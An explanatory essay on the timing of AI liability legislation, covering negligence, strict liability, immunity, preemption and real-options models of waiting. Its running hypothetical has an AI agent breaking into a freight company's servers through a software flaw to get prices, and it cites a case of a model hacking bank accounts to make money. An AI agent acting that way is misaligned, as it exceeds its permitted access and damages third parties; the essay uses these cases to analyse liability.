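# When to legislate on liability for advanced AI: waiting for evidence or acting early

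## Liability law and what remains in force when legislators wait

Liability law determines who bears the cost when one party's conduct or product harms another. Much of it predates computers, and it applies to artificial intelligence (AI) as it does to lorries, drugs and electrical wiring. Since the early 2020s, legislators in the European Union and the United States have debated whether advanced AI needs its own liability rules. The debate concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the "agents" that companies build on them. Agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps, operating other software with little human supervision.

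Much of that debate concerns timing. A legislature that writes a rule now has few accidents and even fewer court judgments to learn from. If it waits, it may write a better rule, but harm continues and the industry settles into practices that are hard to change. Even where no statute deals with AI, an injured party can sue under tort law, the part of civil law that entitles victims of wrongful or dangerous conduct to compensation. Judges made most of this law in common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, while in Germany and France a civil code supplies the general rules. Any case for waiting therefore depends on how well tort law works in the meantime.

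### Rules before the harm and rules after it

Licences and safety standards apply before anything goes wrong. Officials decide what precautions a developer must take, check whether it has taken them, and can fine it or refuse permission even if nobody has suffered a loss. Liability rules usually don't prescribe particular precautions. After a loss, the victim sues, a court decides who was responsible, and a defendant found responsible pays damages, normally equal to the loss. These rules affect companies' conduct before harm occurs only because companies expect such suits.

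In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four factors: whether officials or companies know more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. For AI, some of these factors favour liability and others favour regulation. Developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability. But a large enough accident would leave a developer "judgment-proof", unable to pay the damages a court would award, and someone whose bank password a criminal has stolen with an AI tool may never learn that AI was involved.

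Specialists weigh liability and regulation differently. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, would choose regulation if they had to pick one, partly because no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, think the case for liability is especially strong for extreme risks, because nobody yet knows which precautions to prescribe and liability doesn't require prior agreement on the size of the risk. They want insurance alongside it. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both is generally better than using either alone.

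### One accident under several rules

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to collect prices from freight companies, and one company's prices are behind a login page. The agent exploits a software flaw to get in and corrupts the servers that run the company's warehouses. The freight company has never bought anything from the agent's developer or agreed to its terms. van der Merwe and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. They think it plausible that the developer is liable under existing law.

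Even without a contract, tort law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care towards everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk, including strangers. A customer can negotiate over who bears which risk, as Weil and Arnold point out. Private bargaining fails for strangers such as the freight company, which had no opportunity to negotiate.

The company's most likely claim is negligence, which makes someone liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. The company would have to prove that the developer was careless, perhaps by releasing the agent without testing whether it would break into other people's systems, and that this caused the damage. Courts look to industry practice and expert opinion when they set the standard of care. Breaching a safety statute aimed at that sort of harm is often close to conclusive against a defendant, whereas compliance is ordinarily only evidence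 in its favour. The developer's own published warnings about misbehaving agents would help show that the harm was foreseeable. The company would have a stronger claim for wrecked property than if it had lost only a week's sales, because tort duties are narrower for other kinds of loss.

Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause, however careful they were. The freight company would need to prove causation and loss, but would not need the testing records. Courts apply this rule mainly to unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and hesitate to add others. They also tend not to apply it once a dangerous object has left its maker's hands, but it is less clear how they would treat a developer that runs the agent on its own servers.

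Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, expresses the social cost of a risky activity as x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that spending, and h is the harm. Suppose an accident would cause $10 million in harm, and $200,000 of testing would cut its probability from 5% to 1%. Testing would reduce expected harm from $500,000 to $100,000, so the total cost would be $300,000 with testing and $500,000 without. A strictly liable developer bears this total, so it tests. A developer under a negligence rule also tests, because spending $200,000 on reasonable care frees it from an expected liability of $500,000.

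The remaining $100,000 of expected harm falls on the developer under strict liability and on the freight company under negligence. If releasing the agent is worth $250,000 to the developer before the $200,000 cost of testing, negligence makes the release profitable by $50,000, although its full cost to society is $300,000. Negligence thus allows too much of a risky activity even when each instance is carried out carefully. It also requires the court to work out what precautions were worth taking, whereas under strict liability the court needs to measure only the harm. This is a problem for a policy of waiting, because negligence is the dominant rule in existing law and the one that requires the most knowledge of the technology. Strict liability also has a drawback. AI development benefits people who never pay the developer, so a company that must cover all the harm while collecting only part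 of the benefit may hold back useful systems.

Neither rule gives a developer with $1 million in assets a financial reason to spend $200,000 on testing. Without testing, it expects to pay at most 5% of $1 million, or $50,000.

Product liability, the liability of makers and sellers for harm from defective products, might offer the freight company another route, but it is uncertain whether software counts as a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on the question, and most of it held that software does not count unless it is part of a physical good. Product liability is also less strict than its reputation suggests. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, notes that a plaintiff who challenges a product's design must show a reasonable alternative design, which brings the inquiry close to negligence. *Acting with AI* (2026) adds that product law fits a system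 that works as a bounded tool and fails through a defect, but fits less well when the harm arises, as in the freight company's case, from an agent's extended planning authority.

Still, courts have ways of dealing with opaque machines. Under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court can infer carelessness from an accident that ordinarily happens only when someone was careless. In 2013 a federal court in California let claims over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars proceed even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a precise software bug. Dickinson argues from such precedents that AI should be left to general law, and accepts that a victim who cannot prove a wrong will recover nothing and must rely on insurance.

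It is still unclear how far courts will extend these doctrines. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, announced a project in 2024 called *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which aims to give judges and legislators principles for bodily injury and property damage. The Institute usually restates existing case law, but the project's reporter, Mark Geistfeld of New York University, said there was not enough to restate. The project was still unfinished in May 2026, when the law firm Ballard Spahr summarized an interview with Geistfeld in *Today's Podcast Episode* (2026). The topics it listed as under discussion included whether AI is a product or a service, how to divide liability between a model's developer and the businesses that deploy it, and how to prove causation when even the developer may not understand an output.

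### Four choices inside "wait or act"

A legislature considering the freight company's position could leave the matter to the courts. The company would then sue in negligence, and perhaps also in product liability, with the outcome subject to the uncertainties above.

A legislature could instead impose new liability by statute, which might mean strict liability for damage that AI agents do to third parties. A milder statute could shift the burden of proof or specify what reasonable care requires. Under negligence law, a company may prefer not to investigate risks because its records could later help a plaintiff, so van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to investigate and document them.

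Or the legislature could grant immunity, which bars claims a victim could otherwise bring. Under full immunity, the freight company bears its own loss even if it can prove gross carelessness. The United States gave online platforms broad immunity in 1996 through Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Conditional immunity, often called a safe harbour, protects only companies that meet specified standards.

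Finally, Congress could stop the states from acting by passing a federal law that displaces, or preempts, state law. The effect on the freight company would depend on the law's wording. If it blocks only new state statutes about AI, the old negligence claim survives, but if it also displaces state tort law, the claim is lost unless Congress replaces it.

Of these options, only leaving the matter to the courts is waiting. Immunity and preemption are early action in favour of developers, and Congress or a state legislature would be acting on the same thin evidence that counts against early liability. Immunity also blocks lawsuits that might produce better evidence. Supporters of a shield obscure this distinction when they present it as restraint. Dickinson argues for restraint in general, on the grounds that technology-specific statutes age badly and that large incumbents tend to shape them.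 As stated, that argument counts against a special immunity for AI as much as against a special liability.

There is a respectable case for shielding AI companies from tort claims, since lawsuits can stifle a young industry and a conditional shield at least requires something of companies in return. In early 2025, several commentators were proposing such a shield in return for transparency and outside evaluation. Weil and Arnold object that these measures are light by historical standards, and that a company that has complied would have much less reason to take any other precaution. The objection is persuasive while nobody can write a complete list of necessary precautions, but it would weaken if safety practice matured.

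### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the standard formulation of the general timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change its course fairly easily, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then businesses have invested in the technology and customers have rearranged their lives around it. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct and keeping alternatives available.

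*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with about forty years of experience and rejects the fatalistic reading. Governments cleaned up car exhaust after millions of dirty cars were on the road, because the chemistry of the pollutants was familiar. The risks of civil aviation were much less predictable, but it became very safe because a limited number of expert operators could build in layers of protection. Technologies that consist of diffuse and weakly defined capabilities have been harder to control. General-purpose AI fits that description fairly well, although the freight company's injury, a break-in and ruined servers, is not new.

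The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a current version of the dilemma, which it calls the "evidence dilemma": capabilities advance quickly while evidence about risk arrives slowly, so early action may entrench ineffective measures and late action may leave people exposed. Courts avoid some of this because they rule on accidents that have already happened, though this creates complications when new rules apply to earlier conduct. But laws, like technologies, can become entrenched. An industry that has priced its products on the assumption of immunity will resist losing it. This is an instance of lock-in, where a rule becomes hard to change because people have come to rely on it.

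The "pacing problem" is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. A regulation may take years to write and then apply to products nobody sells any more. Dickinson attributes much of this to ossification, the build-up of required analyses, reviews and expected court challenges that makes agencies slow to issue or update rules. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats Collingridge's dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. The two are still worth distinguishing, because a legislature that could pass a law overnight would have solved the pacing problem but would still not know what accidents with AI agents will typically look like.

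### Who can change the rule

In the United States, state courts make most tort law. A trial judge's ruling on the freight company's claim decides that dispute, and a state's highest court can later abandon a precedent that has worked badly, but only when someone brings a suitable case and refuses to settle it. Most viable claims do settle, and those that don't can take several years or even decades to reach final judgment. Dickinson expects courts to adapt sooner than legislatures when facts change quickly, while van der Merwe and colleagues fear that tort doctrine will develop too slowly to guide AI developers. Both could be right, because courts can be flexible in each case they decide but may wait years for a suitable one.

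State legislatures can override their own courts on tort law and amend the new law in a later session. If one state makes a mistake, the others can still take a different approach. The drawback for developers is that the same accident may lead to liability in one state but not in the next, as already happens with suits against gun manufacturers over mass shootings.

In the European Union, the Commission proposes legislation, and the Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, must normally both agree. A regulation then applies directly. A directive takes longer because each member state has to write it into national law. The Commission can easily withdraw a proposal before adoption, but to amend or repeal an adopted law, the institutions must repeat the procedure, and by then 27 countries may have adjusted their own rules to that law.

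Congress can settle a question for all fifty states at once, but it has the most trouble revisiting its decision. A bill must pass both chambers and get the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. Repeal faces the same obstacles, along with opposition from an organised industry that wants to keep the existing law. A federal immunity or a broad preemption of tort law would therefore be harder to correct than a bad precedent in one state. Congress can reduce this risk with a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it.

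## The value of waiting, calculated

A legislature may be unable to repeal a bad liability law, which gives it a reason to wait for better evidence. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the law is to be a mistake, how much of the damage repeal could undo, how much harm would occur during the delay, and whether legislators would learn anything by waiting. Economists developed methods for weighing such quantities when they studied factories, canals and nature reserves. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the methods cannot determine when to legislate. They do show which disagreements affect the answer, and some of the most heated ones have little effect on it.

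### The same statute now or later

This example concerns a statute that would make developers strictly liable for damage their AI agents do to third parties such as the freight company. The legislature can pass it now or in three years. The figures below are illustrative and measure gains and losses relative to leaving ordinary tort law in force.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that harm from agents is severe, meaning that break-ins like the freight company's are common and negligence suits do little to prevent them. In that case the statute is worth B = 100. If harm is mild, it loses C = 40, because developers hold back useful products to avoid a liability that hardly anyone needed. With p = 0.4 as the chance of severe harm, passing the statute now has an expected value of

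pB − (1 − p)C = 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 40 = 16.

A legislature that had to choose now or never should therefore pass the statute. But suppose it will know for certain in three years whether harm is mild or severe. If harm is mild, it drops the bill and loses nothing. If harm is severe, it passes the statute late, after D = 20 of harm that an earlier statute would have prevented. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × (100 − 20) = 32, twice as much as acting now. On average, the delay allows 8 of preventable harm (0.4 × 20) but avoids a loss of 24 from passing the statute when harm is mild (0.6 × 40).

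Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives a commercial example with the same structure. A firm can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, but next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now yields an expected profit of $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields $386. If the factory costs less than $642, building now is better, because the sales lost during the year outweigh the benefit of avoiding a bad investment. Waiting has this extra value only because the firm cannot get its money back and can still build next year.

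### A test for waiting

So far the example has favoured delay by assuming that three years of waiting would certainly answer the question and that repeal could recover none of the loss C. Let q be the chance that the delay answers the question, and let k be the part of C that repeal cannot recover, which might include compliance spending and products that companies have abandoned for good.

If the legislature passes the statute now and later learns that harm is mild, it repeals the statute and loses only k. If it never finds out, the statute stays and the loss is C. Acting now is therefore worth

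pB − (1 − p)[qk + (1 − q)C].

If the legislature waits and learns nothing, it passes the statute anyway, on the same odds as today. Waiting is worth

p(B − D) − (1 − p)(1 − q)C.

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves a short test. The legislature should wait if

q(1 − p)k > pD.

The left side is the expected saving from avoiding a mistaken statute, and the right side is the expected harm during the delay. Neither side contains B or C, so two legislators may disagree about how much good the statute would do, or how much innovation it would suppress, and still agree on when to pass it, provided they both think it worth passing.

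The test assumes that today's evidence would still justify the statute after the delay, which means p(B − D) must exceed (1 − p)C. The condition holds here, since 32 exceeds 24, but it fails once D passes 40. Above that point, a legislature that had learned nothing would do better to drop the bill, and the test would understate the value of waiting.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of p or D for AI agents, but legislators can still ask how large each would have to be to change the decision. This is called break-even analysis, and Gibson and Tang of the Harvard Kennedy School include it among their methods for assessing AI regulation when ordinary cost–benefit analysis is impractical. The table changes one quantity at a time in the illustrative example. In its last row, r is the probability that the statute can still pass after the delay; elsewhere r is 1.

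| Case | Acting now | Waiting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting case: q = 1, k = 40, D = 20 | 16 | 32 |
| More harm during the delay: D = 60 | 16 | 16 |
| Less chance of an answer: q = 1/3 | 16 | 16 |
| A statute that is easier to undo: k = 13.3 | 32 | 32 |
| A chance to legislate that may pass: r = 1/2 | 16 | 16 |

If waiting is certain to produce an answer, it remains the better choice until the interim harm, D, reaches 60, which is more than half of everything the statute could achieve. The case for waiting is more sensitive to doubts about whether the legislature will learn the answer. If the chance that three years will resolve the question is less than one in three, the legislature should act now. The chance could easily be that low if most AI claims settle out of court during those years.

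k depends on politics as well as economics. Suppose repeal could recover 30 of the 40 lost, leaving k = 10. If repeal is certain to follow bad news, acting now is worth 34 and waiting is worth 32. If an organised industry or a filibuster would block repeal half the time, the expected unrecovered loss rises to 25 and waiting is clearly better. A sunset clause can reduce k.

Some evidence suggests that rules tend to stay in place. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* cites a Deloitte estimate that 67.4% of US regulations have never been updated, and treats this as a sign that irreversibility is built into regulation. That reading is too strong, since some old rules go unchanged because they work, and agency regulations are not liability statutes. The estimate is still a reason to doubt that a legislature will promptly repeal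 provisions that prove mistaken.

### Learning from the statute itself

The test also assumes that the legislature learns equally fast whether or not it has passed the statute. This is doubtful for liability, since lawsuits bring out evidence and the prospect of paying damages gives firms a reason to investigate their own risks. But a harsh statute could slow learning if developers stopped releasing agents and nobody found out how dangerous they were.

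Suppose repeal could recover half the loss, so that k = 20, and delay has an even chance of settling the question. Waiting is worth 20. If the statute leaves the chance of learning unchanged, acting is worth 22. If the statute cuts that chance to one in four, acting is worth 19 and the legislature should wait. If lawsuits raise it to three in four, acting is worth 25. A modest change in the chance of learning under the statute is enough to reverse the decision. Such a change has no effect when k equals C, because discovering a mistake doesn't help the legislature if it can't recover any of the loss.

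The same calculation applies to immunity, with the two outcomes swapped. Granting immunity early is a mistake if harm turns out to be severe, while delaying it causes a loss if harm is mild and the fear of lawsuits has been holding back useful products. Suppose the unrecoverable loss from mistaken immunity is 60 and the loss from delaying justified immunity is 10. If waiting will fully reveal whether harm is severe or mild, it avoids an expected loss of 0.4 × 60 = 24 and adds one of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the legislature should also wait before granting immunity.

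### Quasi-option value

In the starting case, learning contributes 24. Environmental economists call this additional value of postponement quasi-option value. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a project which irreversibly alters a natural area may be worth postponing even when its expected benefits exceed its costs. Quasi-option value does not depend on a dislike of risk, and every figure in the example is a plain average.

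Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines quasi-option value as the value of postponing with learning minus the value of postponing without it. A legislature that waited, learned nothing and then passed the statute on today's odds would get 0.4 × 80 − 0.6 × 40 = 8. One that learned the answer would get 32, so quasi-option value is 24. The remaining 8 is Traeger's simple option value, the value of being able to legislate later even without new information. The legislature should act now only if the statute's present value exceeds the sum of these two option values. The present value is 16 and the sum is 32, so it should wait.

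Writers on investment, such as Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, use "option value" differently. They subtract the best result when the choice is now or never from the best result when the decision-maker is free to wait. Here that gives 32 − 16 = 16, the net gain from waiting. Fisher argued in 2000 that the two measures were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they were not.

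Quasi-option value is never negative, because a decision-maker can ignore information that doesn't help. An opponent of almost any bill can therefore truthfully point to some quasi-option value, but delay is justified only if learning is worth more than the harm that accumulates. If D were 70 in the example, learning would still have value, but waiting would be worth only 12 and the legislature should act.

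### When the chance to legislate may pass

The last row of the table drops the assumption that a legislature can always act later. By the time the evidence arrives, an industry may have become powerful enough to defeat the bill, or Congress may have barred the states from legislating. If r is the probability that the statute can still pass, waiting is worth 32r in the starting case, which is better than acting now only if r exceeds 1/2.

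The less likely the legislature is to learn from waiting, the more confident it needs to be that it will get another opportunity. If delay has only an even chance of settling the question, waiting is worth 20r and is better than acting now only if r exceeds 0.8. The size of the benefit didn't affect the earlier test, but it matters here because a legislature that loses its chance to act loses all of B. If B is 200 and delay is certain to settle the question, acting now is worth 56 and waiting is worth 72r, so r has to exceed 0.78. Supporters of a very valuable law therefore have more reason to fear missing the opportunity to pass it.

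If waiting will reveal how severe the harm is, the legislature will need the statute only if the harm proves severe. The estimate of r should therefore reflect the chance of passing the statute once severe harm is evident, not today's political mood. A conspicuous accident could make passage easier, but slow losses spread over thousands of victims probably would not.

### How far benefits must exceed costs

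Evidence usually arrives gradually, and a legislature can reconsider a bill every year. McDonald and Siegel (1986) derived a rule for this situation in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, and Dixit and Pindyck's book brought it to a wide audience. The approach is called "real options" because it treats the freedom to invest like a financial option to buy a share at a fixed price.

Let V be the present value of the statute's benefits if the legislature passes it today, and let I be the cost that nobody can recover afterwards. V rises and falls unpredictably. The legislature should act once

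V ≥ [β / (β − 1)] × I,

where β is the root greater than 1 of the equation

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0.

The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in V. The symbol r now means the annual discount rate, not the probability of later passage. The symbol δ is the benefit lost by waiting a year, as a share of V. For a liability statute, that loss is mainly the harm the statute would have prevented that year. On average, V grows at the rate r − δ.

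If r and δ are both 0.04 and σ is 0.2, the equation reduces to β(β − 1) = 2, so β = 2 and the multiple β/(β − 1) is also 2. A statute with an unrecoverable cost of $600 million would need expected benefits of $1.2 billion before the legislature should pass it. If δ is 0.10, so that each year of delay loses a tenth of the benefit, the multiple falls to about 1.29 and the threshold to about $774 million. Doubling σ to 0.4, with δ back at 0.04, raises the multiple to about 3.7.

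Volatility makes waiting more valuable because a legislature that waits can pass the bill if V rises and drop it, with no further loss, if V collapses. Larger swings in V therefore increase what the legislature can gain by waiting without increasing what it can lose.

An earlier version, McDonald and Siegel (1982), also covers a project whose value may suddenly fall to zero. That risk has the same effect as a higher discount rate, so it reduces the value of waiting. The permanent loss of an opportunity to legislate can be treated the same way. With a 4% chance each year of losing it, and V otherwise expected to stay level, the multiple of 2 would fall to about 1.64.

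These multiples are hard to apply to a statute. A volatility of 0.2 is about that of the American stock market, but there is no comparable price series for the benefits of AI liability. McDonald and Siegel also assume that the decision-maker knows V today and is uncertain only about its future course, whereas a legislature considering AI agents does not know V today and may not know it much better in three years. The direction of the effects still applies. When costs are unrecoverable, a positive expected benefit is not enough to justify immediate action, and the extra margin required shrinks as the harm from delay grows.

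### Sunk costs and the precision of a law

In 2004, Parisi, Fon and Ghei applied this reasoning to legislation by treating a new law as an investment. Lawmakers spend time and money to produce it, cannot recover either if the law fails, and are unsure of its future benefits. Fagan and Khan write in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules* that the model favours delay to the extent that lawmaking costs cannot be recovered, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule's value is rising over time, and its immediate benefits are small.

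For AI liability, these conditions do not all favor the same choice. The cost of drafting a bill is sunk, but it is small compared with what companies spend in response, so it matters more how much of that spending repeal would waste. The environment is probably not becoming more certain, because new capabilities may raise questions faster than courts can answer them, even as courts decide more cases. The value of a rule is probably rising, since more businesses use agents every year. The immediate benefit of a new statute is only what it adds to existing tort law. If the freight company can already recover in negligence, a strict liability statute helps it less than the size of its loss suggests, but the statute adds a great deal if negligence suits usually fail for lack of proof.

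Parisi, Fon and Ghei also consider that a law in force may itself generate information, and they let the timing of legislation depend on whether politicians prefer early or late results. A legislator who faces an election next year may want a statute to announce now, or may prefer to leave its costs to a successor. Either preference can shift the timing for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

How precisely a law is worded also affects when to pass it. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Obidzinski and Deffains, 2006) starts from the problem that detailed rules become obsolete when their subject changes quickly. A general standard adapts better but gives people less guidance. The paper finds that precision increases the value of waiting, and the published version concludes that a less precise law calls for a shorter delay.

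Suppose one bill requires developers to run specified tests before releasing an agent, while another makes them liable for damage their agents do to strangers. The first may be out of date within a year or two, once agents can do things the tests don't cover. The second can apply to new kinds of agent without amendment, because it leaves the choice of precautions to developers. In the earlier test, the first bill is likely to have a higher k, since companies will have built their procedures around tests that turn out to be useless.

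This is one reason to prefer early liability to early technical rules, although a vague law also has drawbacks. If a statute only requires "reasonable" testing, courts must decide what that means, which may take years. Strict liability avoids part of this problem, but courts must still decide what counts as an agent and who caused the damage, and a legislature can draft those definitions badly too.

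### Harm that cannot be undone

McDonald and Siegel's opening example in 1982 was a canal through Everglades National Park. Digging it would permanently destroy the local ecology, while a decision to postpone it could be reversed at any time. A new statute is partly like the canal, and legislators who make that comparison conclude that they should wait. The uncontrolled spread of AI agents is also partly like the canal, and under that comparison passing the statute preserves the ability to choose later.

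Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, includes two kinds of irreversibility in one model. A policy to stop pollution has sunk costs, which favour delay. But some pollution stays in the environment and builds up during the delay, and later policy cannot quickly remove it, which favours acting early. Ordinary cost–benefit analysis ignores both effects, so it can lead to action that is too early or too late.

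In a numerical example, society can spend $2 billion to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. The pollutant decays by 2% a year, and each ton does $20 of damage annually. The discount rate is 4%, and damage per ton is not expected to grow. Without uncertainty, the policy would be worth adopting once damage reached $16 a ton. If damage per ton has a volatility of 20%, the threshold doubles to $32, so the government should wait because current damage is only $20. If the pollutant never decayed, action would be worthwhile at a lower level of damage, but uncertainty would still double the threshold, from about $10.70 to $21.30.

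Pindyck finds that more uncertainty always leads to more delay in these models, because adopting the policy commits society to all its future costs, whereas waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution. This result assumes that every cost of the policy is sunk, which Pindyck concedes may be extreme. Charles Kolstad found in 1992 that with permanent pollution and no sunk policy costs, faster learning calls for lower initial emissions. If some costs are sunk, uncertainty can favor either earlier or later action. Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, describe how two thresholds, one environmental and one economic, govern policy when pollution is permanent and policy costs are sunk.

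Whether an injury from AI can be undone depends on the kind of injury. The freight company can replace its servers, and an insurer can pay for them. A death is permanent, and so is the release of a model's weights, because copies stay in circulation regardless of any later statute. Insecure agents built into the operations of thousands of firms fall in between, because the firms can replace them at some expense. If a delay leaves behind practices that keep causing injuries after the law changes, legislators who count only the injuries that occur during the delay will set D too low.

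### An accident with no known date

In the real-options rule, uncertainty means that a statute may turn out to be worth more or less than expected. The chance of a single large accident is a different kind of risk, and an increase in it can favour acting earlier.

Suppose a statute costing $200 million would prevent an accident that causes a one-time loss of $1 billion, but only if it passed beforehand. With a 4% discount rate, postponing the statute for a year saves $8 million. If the accident happens during that year, society loses the statute's $800 million net benefit. The expected loss from delay therefore exceeds the savings once the annual chance of the accident is above 1%. At 2%, the expected loss is $16 million, so a year's delay would be justified only if the evidence gathered were worth more than the $8 million difference.

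Fagan and Khan study a version in which the public can also take precautions before the law takes effect. Their examples include residents who prepare for planned flood defences. The later the law is due to take effect, the less people invest in preparing for it, because the disaster may well come first. The best date for the law is therefore earlier than it would be if lawmakers could ignore this response. A liability statute with an announced starting date might similarly prompt developers to test their agents before anyone could sue. But Fagan and Khan assume that lawmakers and citizens want the same outcome. A developer that expects to start paying for the harm it causes may spend the interval lobbying for repeal.

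The calculation also assumes that the statute would prevent $1 billion of harm. A statute may prevent far less harm than an accident would cause, particularly if the developer is judgment-proof. If it prevented only a tenth of a $1 billion loss, its benefit would be $100 million against a cost of $200 million, and it would not be worth passing even if an accident were certain. An insurance requirement could change that if insurers made better precautions a condition of cover.

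Because AI might cause harm on a near-existential scale, Gibson and Tang recommend that policymakers err on the side of caution. They also want regulators to stay free to expand, revise or abandon rules as evidence arrives. Policymakers can follow both recommendations only if early rules are easy to undo. A legislature has to write them that way from the start, before companies have arranged their business around the law.

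## Why liability differs from other regulation

If a legislature postpones a safety standard for AI agents, society goes without its benefits in the meantime, because developers can't be held to the standard before it exists. Delaying liability rules may do less harm. A court can order a developer to pay in 2030 for something it did in 2026, even if the law was unclear in 2026, and a developer that expects such an order has a reason to be careful now. When more developers expect such orders, less harm builds up while legislators wait for evidence.

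### Paying later for conduct now

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow made the general argument in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). Governments often soften a change in the law by compensating the losers, exempting existing activities or delaying the start date. Kaplow compared such relief to free insurance. A company that builds a polluting factory knows the government may restrict pollution, just as it knows demand for its product may fall. If it expects compensation, it will build a dirtier factory than it would if it bore the risk itself. Without relief, companies have reason to anticipate changes in the law and adapt early.

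In the freight company's case, $200,000 of testing reduced expected harm by $400,000. Under strict liability, a developer facing those figures will test if it sees a chance above 50% that it would have to pay for any harm it caused. Under negligence, the chance only needs to be above 40%, because a developer that tests escapes liability altogether and avoids an expected payment of up to $500,000. The prospect of liability can therefore lead developers to test before the law is settled, provided they think they are fairly likely to have to pay.

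Because developers anticipate liability, a bad rule also does harm sooner. If they expect courts to award excessive damages, they will hold back useful products before any court has ruled, and a legislature that waits does nothing to prevent this.

### Courts look back, but statutes usually don't

When a common-law court changes tort law, it normally applies the new rule to the case in front of it, which may involve conduct from years earlier. If the freight company's suit led a state's highest court to adopt strict liability for AI agents in 2030, the developer would owe damages for a break-in in 2026. Courts occasionally limit a new rule to future cases, usually because people relied heavily on the old one.

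Federal courts presume that a statute creating new liability does not apply to earlier conduct unless Congress clearly says it does. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), Barbara Landgraf had sued after a co-worker sexually harassed her at a Texas factory. While her appeal was pending, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which allowed compensatory and punitive damages that earlier federal discrimination law had not. The Supreme Court found no clear statement that the new damages covered earlier conduct, so it refused to apply them. State courts generally start from a similar presumption.

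Congress can overcome the presumption against retroactive laws with clear language, and courts have applied the Superfund law of 1980 to toxic waste that companies dumped before it passed. However, the Constitution limits such laws. In 1998 the Supreme Court blocked a law that would have made Eastern Enterprises pay for the health care of miners it had employed decades earlier.

Kaplow's argument therefore supports waiting for courts more than waiting for a legislature. If developers expect a strict liability statute in 2029 that covers only later conduct, they have little reason to take extra care in 2026, and they may hurry to release agents before the statute takes effect. A statute could remove the advantage of early release by covering every injury after 2029, including injuries from agents already in use. A developer that sold a copy in 2026 might object that this was retroactive. The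 objection would be weaker from a developer that still ran the agent on its own servers, because it could have switched the agent off.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, agrees that expected liability matters more than the damages themselves, but draws the opposite conclusion about timing. Weil argues that legislatures should announce the rules early because litigation may be too slow to give companies clear expectations. The right conclusion depends on the rule. Developers can already expect to pay for plain carelessness, so announcing that would change little. They have much less reason to expect strict liability, so announcing it early could change how they behave.

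### Harm that nobody pays for

Even a settled liability rule affects conduct only if victims can sue under it. In most American states, an injured person has two or three years to sue. The period often starts only when the victim discovers the injury, or should have, but some statutes end a seller's liability a fixed number of years after the sale, whatever the victim knew. The freight company would notice its ruined servers at once, but a business whose customer records an agent had quietly copied might not find out until it was too late to sue. Time limits also mean that a favourable ruling in 2030 would help only victims who had already sued or still could.

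Causation is a larger obstacle, because a plaintiff in a civil case must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. Suppose 1,000 people lose money to online thieves, and an AI tool made a quarter of the thefts possible, but nobody can tell which ones. Each victim can show only a 25% chance that the tool was responsible, so its maker pays for none of the 250 thefts. In 1980 California's highest court relaxed this requirement for women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy, letting them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. Courts have rarely extended that approach to other products.

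The chances of overcoming these obstacles multiply. If there is a 70% chance each that a victim realises AI was involved, that such a victim sues in time and that the suit succeeds, the developer can expect to pay for only 34% of the harm it causes. That is below both the 50% and the 40% needed to make testing worthwhile in the freight company's case. For harms of this kind, then, developers' expectations give a legislature little reason to think that delay would do only minor damage.

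### Developers that cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell found that a company too poor to pay full damages, like the $1 million developer in the freight example, takes too little care. Such a company also has less reason to buy insurance, because part of each premium would cover losses that its victims would otherwise bear.

In the freight example, whether a developer tests depends on how much money it has to lose. Under strict liability, testing cuts the chance of paying from 5% to 1%, so a developer tests only if it has more than $5 million to lose. Under negligence, testing removes the 5% chance of paying, so $4 million is enough. A developer with between $4 million and $5 million would therefore test under negligence but not under strict liability. This is an exception to the usual view that strict liability is the more demanding rule.

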